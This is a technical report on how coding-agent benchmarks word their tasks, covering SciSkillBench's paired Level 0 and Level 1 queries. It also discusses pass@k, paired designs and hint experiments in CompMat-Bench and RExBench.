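# Documented and undocumented task queries in benchmarks for coding agents

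## How benchmarks state a task, and two meanings of "documented"

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do programming work on its own. It reads a request, looks through files, edits code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. Researchers measure such agents with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with an automatic check of each result. The text of a task may name the functions to call and the steps to follow, or it may state only what should exist at the end. Researchers compare scores on the two kinds of text to judge how far an agent can plan for itself and how far it depends on instructions. This comparison is only as reliable as the distinction between the two kinds, and the usual terms for them, "documented" and "undocumented", have two meanings that readers easily confuse.

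### The agent and its runs

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, which this report calls the harness, turns that text into actions. It gives the model tools, manages how much of the earlier work the model can still see, and passes back the output of each command. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is one such harness. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, call this software the scaffold and use "evaluation harness" for the separate machinery that prepares tasks, launches agents and checks outcomes. An agent's score reflects both the harness and the model, because evaluating an agent means evaluating "the harness and the model working together" (Anthropic, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*).

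Two runs of the same agent on the same task can end differently because a language model's output is partly random. Benchmark builders therefore often run the agent on each task several times and count the successes.

### What a benchmark item contains

A benchmark item has a query (the text of the task as the agent receives it), a working environment, and some means of checking the result. ExpertCrowd-SWE, a set of 100 tasks by practising engineers, is a fairly complete example. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the query as a ticket of the sort a senior engineer would hand to a colleague, with a short preamble about the machine the agent is working on. The environment is a container, a self-contained copy of a computer system, which holds a real software project as it stood at one point in its history. The builders withhold the later history so that the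 agent cannot look up what the project's developers did next. They also withhold a reference solution, which is the task author's own working change, and a grader, which consists mostly of programs that test the changed software from outside.

The agent never sees the reference solution, but Vrdoljak and colleagues use it to check each item before release. They run the grader on the reference solution, which must earn full marks, and on the untouched project, which must earn none. If either check fails, the item is faulty and an agent's score on it would mean little.

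Other items are simpler. If the task is a calculation, the item can store the right number and a tolerance. If the task is to change existing software, the check is usually a set of hidden tests, which are programs the agent does not see. *FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses two groups of tests: those that fail on the old code and should pass once the new feature works, and those that pass on the old code and should still pass afterward. In both cases, a researcher can rewrite the query without changing the check, and every experiment with detailed and vague wordings depends on this.

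### Success rate and pass@k

The success rate is the share of all runs that produce a correct result. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of k runs. Two agents can have the same success rate but different pass@k. In an example adapted from *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), each agent attempts three tasks three times, for nine runs in all. Agent A solves each task in one of its three runs. Agent B solves one task in all three runs and never solves the other two.

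| | Correct runs | Success rate | Pass@3 | Share of tasks solved in every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 3 of 9 | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| Agent B | 3 of 9 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

When there are more runs than k, it would be wasteful to pick k of them and throw the rest away. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) contains the standard remedy. For a task with n runs, of which c are correct, the estimate is

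pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all tasks, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k runs, drawn at random from the n, are all failures. For Agent A and k = 2 there are three ways to choose two runs, and one of them picks both failures, so pass@2 is 2/3. A tempting shortcut takes the success rate p and computes 1 − (1 − p)^k. It gives 5/9 here, and it errs on the low side in general.

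The choice of measure affects any comparison of queries. Suppose an agent solves every task in all three runs, but with a vaguer query it solves each task in only one run of three. Its success rate falls by two thirds, but pass@3 stays the same because it requires only one correct run per task.

### Documented in the query, documented in the library

The contrast in the title comes from SciSkillBench, a benchmark in chemistry and materials science. *CASCADE* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the benchmark's "code adaptation from the documentation" tasks with its "undocumented queries", and poses both kinds with and without function names. So a "documented" task might mean either of two separate things, a task whose code can be adapted from the documentation or a task that gives function names.

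"Documented" can refer to how a query is worded or to what has been published about solving the task. In the first sense, a detailed query names functions, steps or other parts of the method, while an open query states the result wanted and leaves most of the method to the agent. In the second sense, a task is documented if the agent can adapt a solution from published documentation or examples. It is undocumented if no published worked solution exists, so the agent has to combine or explore tools itself.

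Two invented tasks illustrate the difference. Suppose an image library's manual contains a short program for making thumbnails, and nobody has ever published a program for one choir's attendance files.

| | Detailed query | Open query |
|---|---|---|
| **Documented task** | Open each picture in `photos` with `Image.open`, shrink it with `thumbnail((128, 128))`, and use `save` to write it to `thumbs` as a JPEG under the same name. | For each picture in `photos`, put a JPEG copy under the same name in `thumbs`, with the same proportions and a longer side of 128 pixels. |
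| **Undocumented task** | Read the rehearsal dates from `calendar.ics` with `Calendar.from_ical`. Load `absences.csv` with `read_csv`, keep the altos, and count them per date with `groupby`. Write the rehearsal dates with more than three absent altos to `short.txt`, one per line, earliest first. | Write to `short.txt` the dates of all rehearsals at which more than three altos will be absent, one per line, earliest first. The rehearsals are in `calendar.ics` and the absences in `absences.csv`. |

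All four combinations are possible, so the amount of detail in a query does not determine whether a worked solution has been published. The detailed choir query names every function, but the agent still has to combine pieces that no published example combines, including two files that may write their dates differently. The open thumbnail query names no functions, but an agent that finds the right page of the manual needs to change little more than a folder name. Success on the thumbnail query is therefore evidence that the agent can search or remember, but only weak evidence that it can plan.

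Published documentation also helps only an agent that can access it. On a machine without internet access, the manual must already be in the environment or have been in the model's training data. An undocumented task becomes documented once somebody posts the answer. Vrdoljak and colleagues forbid their task writers to reuse bugs already fixed in public, and they keep 76 of their 100 tasks private.

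Documentation can also match a task more or less closely. A typical manual entry for a function has a description, a list of parameters and some example code. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turned the examples into programming tasks by cutting the line that calls the function and having a model fill the gap, given the lines before it and the expected output. In most of the paper's experiments with manuals, the function's entry still contained the original example. In another, the entry had a different example of the same function, whose output did not match the task. Both set-ups count as documented, but the model can copy the answer only when the original example is there. *DS-1000* (2022) varied its problems, which came from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, in a similar way. It reworded some so that the old solution still worked and altered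 others so that it did not, to guard against memorised answers.

### Method information and goal information

A query contains two kinds of information. Method information describes how to reach the result, such as which functions to call, in what order, and which files to edit. Goal information defines what counts as a correct result, including the output format and any constraints. In the table above, the two queries in each row differ in method information but match in goal information as closely as ordinary English allows.

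If the thumbnail task leaves out the function names, the agent has to choose a library, find the functions and put them in order. It may well choose a different library from the one the task's author had in mind, but this does no harm, because a test that measures the finished pictures can pass however they were made. The task is still solvable, but it now also requires planning.

If the query omits "128 pixels" instead, copies of 100 pixels and copies of 200 pixels both satisfy it, but a hidden test that expects 128 rejects both. The agent cannot work out the number by planning. Unless it can ask, a drop in its score after such a cut mostly reflects how often it correctly guesses what the author intended. Anthropic's rule of thumb for spotting this problem is that two experts in the field, working independently, should reach the same verdict on whether a result passes.

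But the query need not contain all the goal information. Vrdoljak and colleagues hold that difficulty must come "from reasoning, never from withheld information", yet they allow tasks that depend on a project's unwritten conventions, because an agent can discover those by reading the code. They rule out tasks that depend on facts found nowhere in the project, and graders that accept only one implementation when nothing in the query signals which. A query can leave information out if the agent can recover it elsewhere. The same holds for method information, since an agent can do without a function's name only if it can find the function or write a substitute.

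A function name can be either method or goal information. The name of an existing function that the agent could call is method information. The name of a new function that the agent is to write is goal information if a hidden test calls the function by that name. Zhou and colleagues include such names in their queries because sound implementations might otherwise fail tests that require a particular interface. Some phrases describe both a step and a result. An instruction to shrink the pictures with a certain filter describes a step, but the filter also determines the colour of every pixel. It is part of the goal if the test compares pixels, but not if the test only measures width and height. Sorting a query's words into the two classes therefore requires looking at the grader.

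"More detail" is therefore an imprecise description of an experiment. In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) wrote each programming problem in 41 versions, ranging from a bare function signature to a full specification, and graded solutions to all of them with the same hidden tests. They made most of the versions by summarising the full text to a word limit or by deleting paragraphs and blocks of sentences. The full texts contain both goal information (descriptions of inputs and outputs and the treatment of unusual cases) and method information (stepwise instructions), so a deletion can remove either. The design measures how scores change with the amount of detail and was never meant to isolate planning.

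### Why the same task should appear twice

The simplest comparison of detailed and open queries, averaging the scores on different tasks of each kind, can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the task. If an agent succeeds on the detailed thumbnail query and fails on the open choir query, the difference could come from the wording, the task, or both.

Published benchmarks have this problem when readers compare them. Shayanfar and colleagues studied 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks, including FEA-Bench and FeatBench, which are both presented as tests of building new features. FEA-Bench gives the agent function signatures and descriptions, and FeatBench does not. The tasks also differ, since FEA-Bench's changes add new functions or classes and FeatBench's modify existing functions. A difference between an agent's scores on the two could therefore come from the signatures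 and descriptions or from the kind of work.

In a paired design, each task appears in two or more versions with the same correct answer. The score gap is the score on the detailed queries minus the score on the open ones. Differences in difficulty between tasks cancel because both scores cover the same tasks.

Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. Wang (2025) explains this with exams in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. If one candidate scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both took the same exam, the ten-point gap is better evidence that one candidate is stronger. Running each task more times doesn't solve this problem, because it averages out the agent's own variability but not the luck in which tasks were chosen.

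Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the algebra for two models on the same questions, and it carries over directly to two wordings of the same tasks. Write d for a task's score under the detailed query and o for its score under the open one. With n tasks, the variance of the average difference is

(Var(d) + Var(o) − 2 Cov(d, o)) / n.

The covariance term is positive when tasks that are easy in one wording tend to be easy in the other, which one would expect. With separate sets of tasks it drops out, and the uncertainty is larger. Take an example of Miller's, in which both sets of scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that each has a variance of 1/12, and their correlation is 0.5, which makes the covariance 1/24. The sum in the brackets is then 1/12, against 1/6 for separate sets of tasks, so pairing halves the variance at no cost. (Miller's paper gives the saving as a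 third, which does not follow from the formula.)

Paired versions of a task can differ in more than the method information. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), an early paired benchmark, tests whether agents can reproduce the results of 90 scientific papers from their code, with the same questions at three levels of help. At the hardest level, the agent gets the README file and has to install and run everything itself. At the middle level, it also gets a Dockerfile, a recipe for building the environment, and instructions for running it. At the easiest level, it gets the complete output of a successful run and only has to find the answers in it. The hardest level differs from the middle one mostly in having less guidance. But at the middle level the agent has to produce the output it was given at the easiest level, so a difference in scores between those two levels does not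 measure planning.

Pairing is also much easier along the rows of the table of queries than down its columns. It is easy to write a second query for the thumbnail task, but no one can make the same task undocumented while its solution is in a public manual. A researcher can withhold the manual, as Chen and colleagues did in one of their conditions, but the model may have memorized it during training. A researcher can instead alter the task until the published solution no longer fits, as in DS-1000, but this also changes the correct answer, so the two versions are no longer the same task.

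## SciSkillBench: the same tasks with and without function names

SciSkillBench, the source of the phrase "undocumented queries", pairs two versions of each query that differ mostly in whether they name functions. Huang and colleagues released it in December 2025 with CASCADE, an agent for materials science and chemistry research, and revised their paper in January 2026. They count 116 tasks, 58 at Level 0 and 58 at Level 1. At Level 0, the user names key functions or the main steps of a procedure and leaves the coding details and error recovery to the agent. At Level 1, the user states the objective and gives little guidance on how to reach it.

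The 116 tasks are 58 problems, each worded in two ways. The benchmark stores each problem as one record, with both versions of the query in a single field and the answer, its unit and the permitted error in other fields. The task counts for each type of work are all even, as expected if each problem is counted twice: 22 in data retrieval, 24 in data analysis, 4 in data management, 26 in data processing, 32 in simulation and 8 with specialised models and toolkits.

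According to Huang and colleagues, Level 0 queries are closer to what computational scientists would write, and Level 1 queries to what experimental scientists would write. If so, the score gap shows how much worse an agent serves experimental scientists than computational ones. The published queries only partly fit this description. One Level 1 query specifies a file pattern for a download and the batch size of a computation, details that few experimental scientists would think to include.

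### What the Level 1 wording removes

That query belongs to the aspirin task, which Huang and colleagues give as an example of straightforward adaptation from documentation. The task uses mlip, a library for machine-learning interatomic potentials, which are models that predict the energy of a group of atoms, and the forces on them, from their positions. At Level 0, the agent has to download a trained model and example data with `snapshot_download`, load the model with `load_model_from_zip`, apply it to a file of aspirin structures with `run_batched_inference`, and report the energy and forces for one structure.

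The Level 1 version drops the three function names and keeps everything else, including the order of the steps, the file names and the batch size. The missing names are easy to reconstruct, because the text still contains `repo_id` and `allow_patterns`, which are parameters of `snapshot_download`, and the phrase "run batched inference" is the third function's name without its underscores. Since the query still spells out every step, an agent that succeeds at Level 0 and fails at Level 1 probably had trouble finding functions in a library, and the failure is weak evidence about planning.

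The Na2O and TiO2 task, an example from the "undocumented queries", loses more. It concerns the reaction between sodium oxide and titanium dioxide at 600 kelvin. The agent has to find the product phase with the most negative reaction free energy, and report its composition and that energy in kJ/mol. The natural route uses pymatgen, a Python library for materials analysis, and has five steps:

1. Collect computed energies for the known compounds of sodium, titanium and oxygen.
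2. Convert them to free energies at 600 K, because the usual computed energies describe a crystal at absolute zero.
3. Build a phase diagram, which shows the stable compounds at each overall composition.
4. Combine the two oxides in different proportions, and work out from the phase diagram which products form and how much the free energy changes.
5. Pick the reaction with the most negative change.

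The Level 0 query names `GibbsComputedStructureEntry` for step 2 and `InterfacialReactivity` for step 4, and describes steps 4 and 5 in words. At Level 1, the only guidance is to construct "a suitable phase diagram" and to use pymatgen's built-in functions. The agent has to realise that a diagram for absolute zero is not suitable at 600 K, and then discover that pymatgen can model a reaction at an interface. This takes planning and some knowledge of thermodynamics. Neither query specifies where the energies in step 1 come from, so even at Level 0 the agent has to work out part of the method.

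An agent can also learn a little about the goal from the class names. `GibbsComputedStructureEntry` estimates free energies with a particular approximation. An agent that took free energies from tables of measured values instead could get a different number and fail, even though its chemistry was sound. The Level 1 query reduces this risk by requiring pymatgen, which is a good reason to leave the library's name in.

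Other pairs fall between these two. The Level 1 query on OBELiX, a dataset of lithium electrolytes, still names a transformation class, which is ready-made code for converting one crystal structure into another. Huang and colleagues also print two pairs that they left out of the scoring because the websites hosting the data sometimes refused repeated requests. The table lists them alongside the aspirin and oxide tasks.

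| Task | Only in the Level 0 query | In both queries |
|---|---|---|
| Aspirin energies | Three function names | Library, download source, model file, data file, batch size, order of steps, output |
| Na2O and TiO2 | Two class names, the idea of modelling an interface, how to pick the answer | Library, need for a phase diagram, temperature, output format |
| Energy of one molecule in a published test set (not scored) | Download address and function, name of the model | Title of the paper, size of the model, chemical formula |
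| Summary of a published dataset (not scored) | Address of the data file, download function, layout of the file | Address of the dataset's page, quantities to report, output order |

A Level 0 query can also contain a warning. In a task on the compound Ti3AlC2, the agent compares a formation energy predicted by CHGNet, a machine-learning potential, with a value from the Materials Project, a public database of computed properties. The Level 0 query names the database's search function and states that CHGNet has no built-in method for formation energies, so the agent must find all the related structures and relax them (move their atoms to the positions of lowest energy). With this information, the agent doesn't have to search for a method that doesn't exist or work out that part of the plan itself.

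The average score gap therefore combines tasks where the agent only has to look up a name and tasks where it has to work out a procedure. Both kinds count equally, and the share of each depends on how the two team members who curated the benchmark happened to phrase each pair.

### Missing and misleading documentation

The problems also vary in what has been published about them. Huang and colleagues list straightforward adaptation of example code, combining several examples, undocumented queries, packages too new for most models' training data, and outdated or misleading documentation. "Undocumented" here must refer to the combination of tools, since `InterfacialReactivity` itself is a public part of a widely used library.

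Outdated documentation changes what the score gap measures. For example, the online documentation for pymatgen-db, a tool for managing materials data in a database, does not match its code. An agent given the Level 1 query is likely to find the documentation, copy what it recommends and get an error. It then has to conclude that the documentation is wrong and look for the answer in the installed code. The Level 0 query names the right function, so the agent can avoid the error without knowing that the documentation is wrong. In these items, the gap reflects how well the agent copes with bad documentation, and an agent that plans well but trusts documentation would do badly.

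The paper gives no separate scores for documented and undocumented tasks. It breaks results down by the six types of work and by difficulty, but neither breakdown separates tasks with a worked solution from those without one. Each record has fields for the official documentation and a reference link, so another researcher could sort the problems and compute these scores, although the two groups would contain different problems.

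The benchmark's public release has also made the "undocumented" label less reliable. Each record has a field for the solution code or process, and the benchmark is now on Figshare. During the original tests, the CASCADE software blocked access to the folder that held the tasks and results, but a newer agent with web search, or a newer model trained on the files, may have the worked solutions.

Outside the benchmark, Huang and colleagues asked CASCADE to submit a synthesis to their automated laboratory through Alab-GPSS, an in-house package that has no documentation and has never been online. The agent had to learn the package from its source code. When a function for balancing the chemical reaction did not work properly, the agent did the calculation directly, and it submitted the job after several attempts. The researchers checked the code before they switched on the equipment. This shows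 that an agent can work from source code alone, but it is a single demonstration, and there is no version of the task with function names to compare it with.

### The four systems and the grading

Huang and colleagues compared four systems, three of which they built. Each of those three has one agent that writes a solution, a second that runs it, and a third that puts the result into the required form.

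In the Native system, the model writes the program without any tools. The system can install missing packages, but it runs the program only once and does not repair it. Search and Debug gives web search to the agent that writes the program and lets the agent that runs it correct errors repeatedly.

DeepSolver is the problem-solving part of CASCADE. Its first agent searches the web, extracts example code from the pages it finds and can check whether a function exists before using it. If the program fails, three debugging agents work on it in parallel with different strategies, such as inspecting objects while the program runs or mapping the structure of an installed package. A final agent picks the best result. For the benchmark, the researchers turned off CASCADE's long-term memory and gave no human help.

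The remaining system is Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers describe as Anthropic's best coding model at the time. It had web search and all its usual tools, and it ran in a container that the researchers reset after each run. They ran each of their own three systems with nine models, eight from OpenAI and one open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder-30B.

DeepSolver seems to have developed from an earlier agent for the same field. *SkillPuzzler* describes four agents with 15 general-purpose tools. With OpenAI's o3, they reached 96.7% accuracy on a benchmark of 74 tasks. DeepSolver with o3 scored 91.8% on the 116 tasks of SciSkillBench, but the tasks differ, so the lower score does not mean that the agent got worse.

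Every system attempted each query three times. Each query specifies the output format and unit, and a program compares the agent's answer with the stored one. Answers from database lookups must match almost exactly, while simulation results may deviate by an amount that would be acceptable in research. The program checks only the final answer, so an agent at Level 1 loses no credit for using other functions, but a correct number from a flawed calculation also passes.

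The scores exclude a small number of runs in which the system itself failed, for example because the software could not parse a model's output. There should be 174 runs at each level, three for each of the 58 problems. The percentages for the leading result, GPT-5 in DeepSolver, match 164 correct runs out of 170 at Level 0 and 154 out of 171 at Level 1. Counting the missing runs as failures would shrink the gap between the levels only slightly, from 6.4 points to 5.7. Claude Code's percentages fit the full 174 runs at both levels, so the exclusions slightly favour DeepSolver in a comparison of the two.

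### Scores at the two levels

The table gives success rates for some of the 28 combinations of model and system. The gaps were calculated from the published figures before rounding.

| Model and system | Level 0 (%) | Level 1 (%) | Score gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Native | 39.5 | 31.2 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5, Search and Debug | 94.7 | 84.8 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5, DeepSolver | 96.5 | 90.1 | 6.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 90.2 | 74.7 | 15.5 |
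| GPT-4.1-mini, Search and Debug | 55.8 | 35.0 | 20.7 |
| o4-mini, DeepSolver | 86.6 | 86.0 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, Search and Debug | 3.6 | 7.9 | −4.3 |

Level 0 has the higher success rate in 27 of the 28 combinations. The exception is GPT-4.1-nano with Search and Debug, whose percentages correspond to about 6 correct runs at Level 0 and 13 at Level 1. The model fails nearly every run at both levels, so its results can't show whether function names help. Huang and colleagues attribute its low scores to its limited ability to follow the prompts and use the tools.

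In DeepSolver, o4-mini has almost no gap, which is more interesting because the same model has a gap of 13.8 points with Search and Debug. But this may be partly luck. The paper's pass@1 uses only the first of the three runs, and on that measure the gap is 3.8 points (84.5% against 80.7%). A single run can differ from the overall result by several points. At Level 1, GPT-5 in the Native system solved 25.9% of the problems on its first attempt and 31.2% over all three.

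DeepSolver improves results on both wordings, but there is little sign that it specifically makes up for missing function names. Its overall success rate is higher than that of Search and Debug with every model, by 17.5 points on average. The average gap between Level 0 and Level 1 barely changes, from 11.0 points with Search and Debug to 9.9 with DeepSolver, and it narrows for four models and widens for five. With GPT-4.1, for instance, DeepSolver raises Level 0 from 47.7% to 71.7% and Level 1 from 33.3% to 54.0%, so the gap grows from 14.3 to 17.7 points.

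The Native system has the smallest average gap, 4.4 points, but this does not mean it relies least on function names to plan. Its program runs once and any mistake ends the attempt, so many of its Level 0 attempts probably failed for reasons that a function name could not fix. Gaps in points are also hard to compare between systems that score 30% and 90%, so the later discussion of score gaps uses odds ratios and margins of error.

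Repeated attempts close some of the gap for strong systems. In three attempts, GPT-5 in DeepSolver solved every problem at least once at Level 0 and all but two at Level 1, so its gap in pass@3 is 3.4 points. Claude Code improved less. It never solved 4 of the problems at Level 0 and 10 at Level 1. Both levels use the same problems, so Claude Code solved at least six of them with the function names but never without them. Any one of these could be due to chance, but they are the place to look for tasks in which the names made a real difference. We cannot tell from the score alone whether they resemble the aspirin task, the oxide task or the task with the outdated manual.

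### Taking away search or debugging

Huang and colleagues also ran DeepSolver with parts removed. One version had no web search and no tools for extracting example code from web pages. Another had none of what they call self-reflection, which covers the check that functions exist and all the debugging agents, so the program ran only once.

Function names may help mainly because they save the agent a search. If so, removing search should hurt more at Level 1, where the agent has to find the name itself. The next table shows success rates for five models with the full system and without search.

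| Model | Level 0: full / no search (%) | Level 1: full / no search (%) | Score gap: full / no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.5 / 90.3 | 90.1 / 80.4 | 6.4 / 9.9 |
| o4-mini | 86.6 / 77.8 | 86.0 / 69.3 | 0.7 / 8.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.7 / 80.7 | 54.0 / 63.3 | 17.7 / 17.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 72.1 / 37.3 | 57.2 / 23.1 | 14.9 / 14.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 60.8 / 43.3 | 53.8 / 40.8 | 7.1 / 2.5 |

GPT-5 and o4-mini behave as the hypothesis predicts. But without search, Qwen3-Coder-30B loses about 35 points at both levels, GPT-5-nano loses more at Level 0, and GPT-4.1 improves. In its recorded runs, GPT-4.1 rarely used the search tools when it had them, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the extra tools and instructions distracted it.

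To call a function, an agent needs to know its arguments and the form of its input and result, as well as its name. This may be why search helped just as much when the query already named the functions. GPT-5 without self-reflection can search and GPT-5 in the Native system cannot, but both run their program only once. The version with search scored 28 points higher at Level 0 (67.8% against 39.5%) and 26 points higher at Level 1 (57.5% against 31.2%).

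Debugging affected GPT-5's success rate more than the wording of the query did. Removing self-reflection lowered the rate at Level 0 by 29 points, whereas the full system lost 6.4 points between Level 0 and Level 1. Without search, GPT-5 still solved four fifths of the Level 1 queries. Even when neither the query nor the web provided the method, it could inspect the installed packages, run code and learn from the errors.

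### A difficulty measure made from the same scores

Huang and colleagues measured the difficulty of each Level 1 item with P, a measure used in educational testing. P is the share of 28 configurations that solved the item in at least one of three runs. They call the 37 items with a P of at least 0.5 simple and the other 21 difficult. They report that DeepSolver's pass@3 declines much less from simple to difficult items than that of the other systems, and conclude that DeepSolver handles complex tools better.

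The argument is partly circular. The number 28 matches the main comparison (nine models in each of three systems, plus Claude Code), so the systems being compared also determine which items are difficult. An item is classed as difficult because most of these configurations failed it, so a typical configuration must do worse on difficult items. Since 18 of the 28 are Native or Search and Debug configurations, the steep decline of those systems largely follows from the definition.

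The contrast also partly reflects how many Level 1 items each system left unsolved. GPT-5 in DeepSolver left two, so even if both were difficult, it would have solved 19 of the 21 difficult items, or 90%. Claude Code left ten, so its result could have been as low as 11 of 21, or 52%. A fairer test would use an independent measure of each item's difficulty, such as a chemist's rating made in advance or results from models and systems outside the comparison.

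Comparisons between systems within the difficult group are less affected. Qwen3-Coder-30B solved none of the difficult items with Search and Debug but nearly half with DeepSolver, a difference the label alone could hardly produce.

It is also unclear why the difficult items are difficult. Three of the four published examples use ORCA or xtb, which are separate quantum chemistry programs, so some agents may have struggled to install and run them. The fourth is about the decomposition of a lithium manganese oxide, and its text includes the name of the pymatgen function to use, `get_decomp_and_phase_separation_energy`. Either a Level 1 query kept its function name, or the appendix printed the Level 0 wording by mistake. If the query did include the name, most configurations failed anyway.

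P would be poorly suited to testing whether function names help more on hard problems. It selects problems on which agents did badly at Level 1, and some of those poor results are bad luck. Agents would tend to do better on the same problems at Level 0 even if the names had no effect, which would exaggerate the gap for hard problems.

### A later test with newer models

These scores come from 2025 models, and nobody seems to have published SciSkillBench results for the models of late 2026. The nearest later evidence comes from *CompMat-Bench* (Zhang, Felix and colleagues, 2026), a different benchmark in the same field. *CompMat-Bench* turns 15 recent studies in computational materials science into 94 tasks, each with a full-guidance and a reduced-guidance prompt. The reduced prompt omits guidance on the method that the grader does not check, and everything else stays the same.

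In 42 tasks there was nothing to remove, so the two prompts are identical. Of the other 52 tasks, 34 lose explicit guidance on the method or its implementation, and 18 lose explanations or hints. Zhang and colleagues compare the prompts only on these 52 tasks, since the identical pairs would dilute the difference.

Prompts can leave out more than they do in SciSkillBench. In one task, about how vibrations cross the boundary between silicon and germanium, the full prompt names the method (atomistic Green's functions), explains how to recognise a vibration that travels towards the boundary, and sets out the mathematical conventions. The reduced prompt omits these details and keeps the input file, the definitions of the quantities to report, the required accuracy and the output format, so the agent has to choose the physical method as well as the code.

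Even so, the stronger models lost little on single tasks. Reduced guidance lowered the pass rate of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 9 points and that of Gemini 3.8 Flash by 7, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same with both prompts. Each model had only one run per task, so differences of a few points could be chance.

The results were different for longer tasks. Zhang and colleagues combined related tasks into eight workflows of three or four stages, in which the agent had to run every calculation itself and use its own results in later stages. Each model attempted each workflow three times with each prompt.

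| Model | Workflows with full guidance | Workflows with reduced guidance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 of 24 runs | 12 of 24 runs |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 24 of 24 | 21 of 24 |

For GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, guidance on the method seems to matter once the task is long. Zhang and colleagues point out that a long workflow with reduced guidance requires the agent to plan the whole calculation, but they do not attribute the extra failures to planning alone. When guidance was reduced, GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs rose from two, both with a wrong physical choice, to six. Of those six, two had a wrong physical choice, three implemented a correct choice wrongly, and one ran out of time or could not be classified. With only eight workflows, trouble in one or two could account for much of the difference. GPT-6.2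 Astra, the newest OpenAI model in the study, attempted only single tasks with full guidance, so its performance with full and reduced guidance cannot be compared.

The agents in *CompMat-Bench* had the manuals for the simulation software but no internet access, and even a correct manual could mislead them. One task required input files for LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms, for a material with six atom types. One line in these files needs an element name for each type. The manual's example has two types and gives no rule for other numbers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all wrote two names, and did so again in all 15 repeated runs. They had to prepare the files without running LAMMPS, so they got no error message showing that the example did not fit.

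## RExBench, ScienceAgentBench and SWE-bench Science: hints added to research coding tasks

The hints in SciSkillBench are small, often just the name of a function. RExBench, ScienceAgentBench and SWE-bench Science, which are built from research code, test larger hints, such as where to edit, the steps of a solution, or the science behind a bug. Each hint is written for one task, unlike skill files, which are reused across many. All three benchmarks compare agents on the same tasks with and without hints. The hints raised scores more often than they lowered them, but the gains were modest.

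### Extending published research code

*RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can carry out follow-up experiments in AI research. Each of its 12 tasks extends a published paper, usually one about language models. The agent gets the paper, its code and an instruction that describes the extension, and has to change the code so that the new experiment runs and saves its results.

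One task extends WinoDict, a study of whether a language model can learn an invented word from a definition in its prompt. The extension replaces the invented words with real English ones to test whether their existing meanings interfere with learning the new ones. The agent must draw replacements from lists of common and rare words, inflect each one to fit its sentence, run a language model on the new questions and save three files of results.

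The instruction leaves the design of the code to the agent, but it still contains some method information. It gives the prompt template, the location of the model and two libraries for inflecting the words. Edwards and colleagues described the method in general terms, but they specified choices that could change the numerical results and gave settings that the agent could not have found in the paper or the code. The tasks are undocumented because, as far as the researchers know, nobody has published these extensions as changes to the original code. The researchers keep their own solutions private.

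A domain expert wrote a working version of each extension and recorded its results. The researchers run the agent's changed code on the same kind of machine and compare its results with the expert's. If the experiment is deterministic, the agent's output must match exactly. Otherwise, they run the expert's version five times and accept any result within two standard deviations of the mean. An agent can solve the task in any way that produces the right numbers. Edwards and colleagues found no case where this check accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one.

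The experiments combined six language models with two harnesses. OpenHands works in many small steps, with tools for searching and editing files. Aider, as configured for these experiments, chooses which files to change and then writes all the changes at once. Neither harness could run Python, so the agents submitted untested code. This probably hurt their results considerably, since GPT-5 did much worse in SciSkillBench without its debugging tools. Each agent attempted each task five times, for a total of 60 runs at each level of help.

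### Location hints and step-by-step hints

There are two kinds of hint. Location hints name a function and file to edit, point to the README for certain settings, or repeat a detail that is hard to find in the material, such as the number of a special token. Step-by-step hints break the expert's solution into concrete implementation steps, and an agent that gets them also gets the location hints. Location hints mostly save the agent some searching, because everything in them was already somewhere in its material, while step-by-step hints also spare it much of the planning.

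The table gives success rates for some of the agents.

| Model and harness | No hints (%) | Location hints (%) | Location and step-by-step hints (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus, OpenHands | 42 | 62 | 50 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenHands | 33 | 43 | 43 |
| GPT-5, OpenHands | 27 | 37 | 43 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenHands | 27 | 40 | 35 |
| o4-mini, OpenHands | 8 | 22 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1, OpenHands | 0 | 0 | 10 |
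| Claude 4 Sonnet, aider | 13 | 20 | 17 |
| o4-mini, aider | 3 | 20 | 17 |

Without hints, the best agent in the main experiment was Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands, at 33%. With hints, no agent got above 43%, so the paper's abstract puts the best performance below 44%. But Claude 4.5 Opus, added later in an appendix, reached 62% with location hints. That model is well behind those of late 2026.

Location hints raised the success rate for nine of the 14 combinations of model and harness, counting Claude 4.5 Opus, and lowered it for two. Adding the steps raised it for five and lowered it for seven. Some agents were too weak to use any help. For example, DeepSeek-R1 in aider often submitted no changes, and it failed every run at every hint level.

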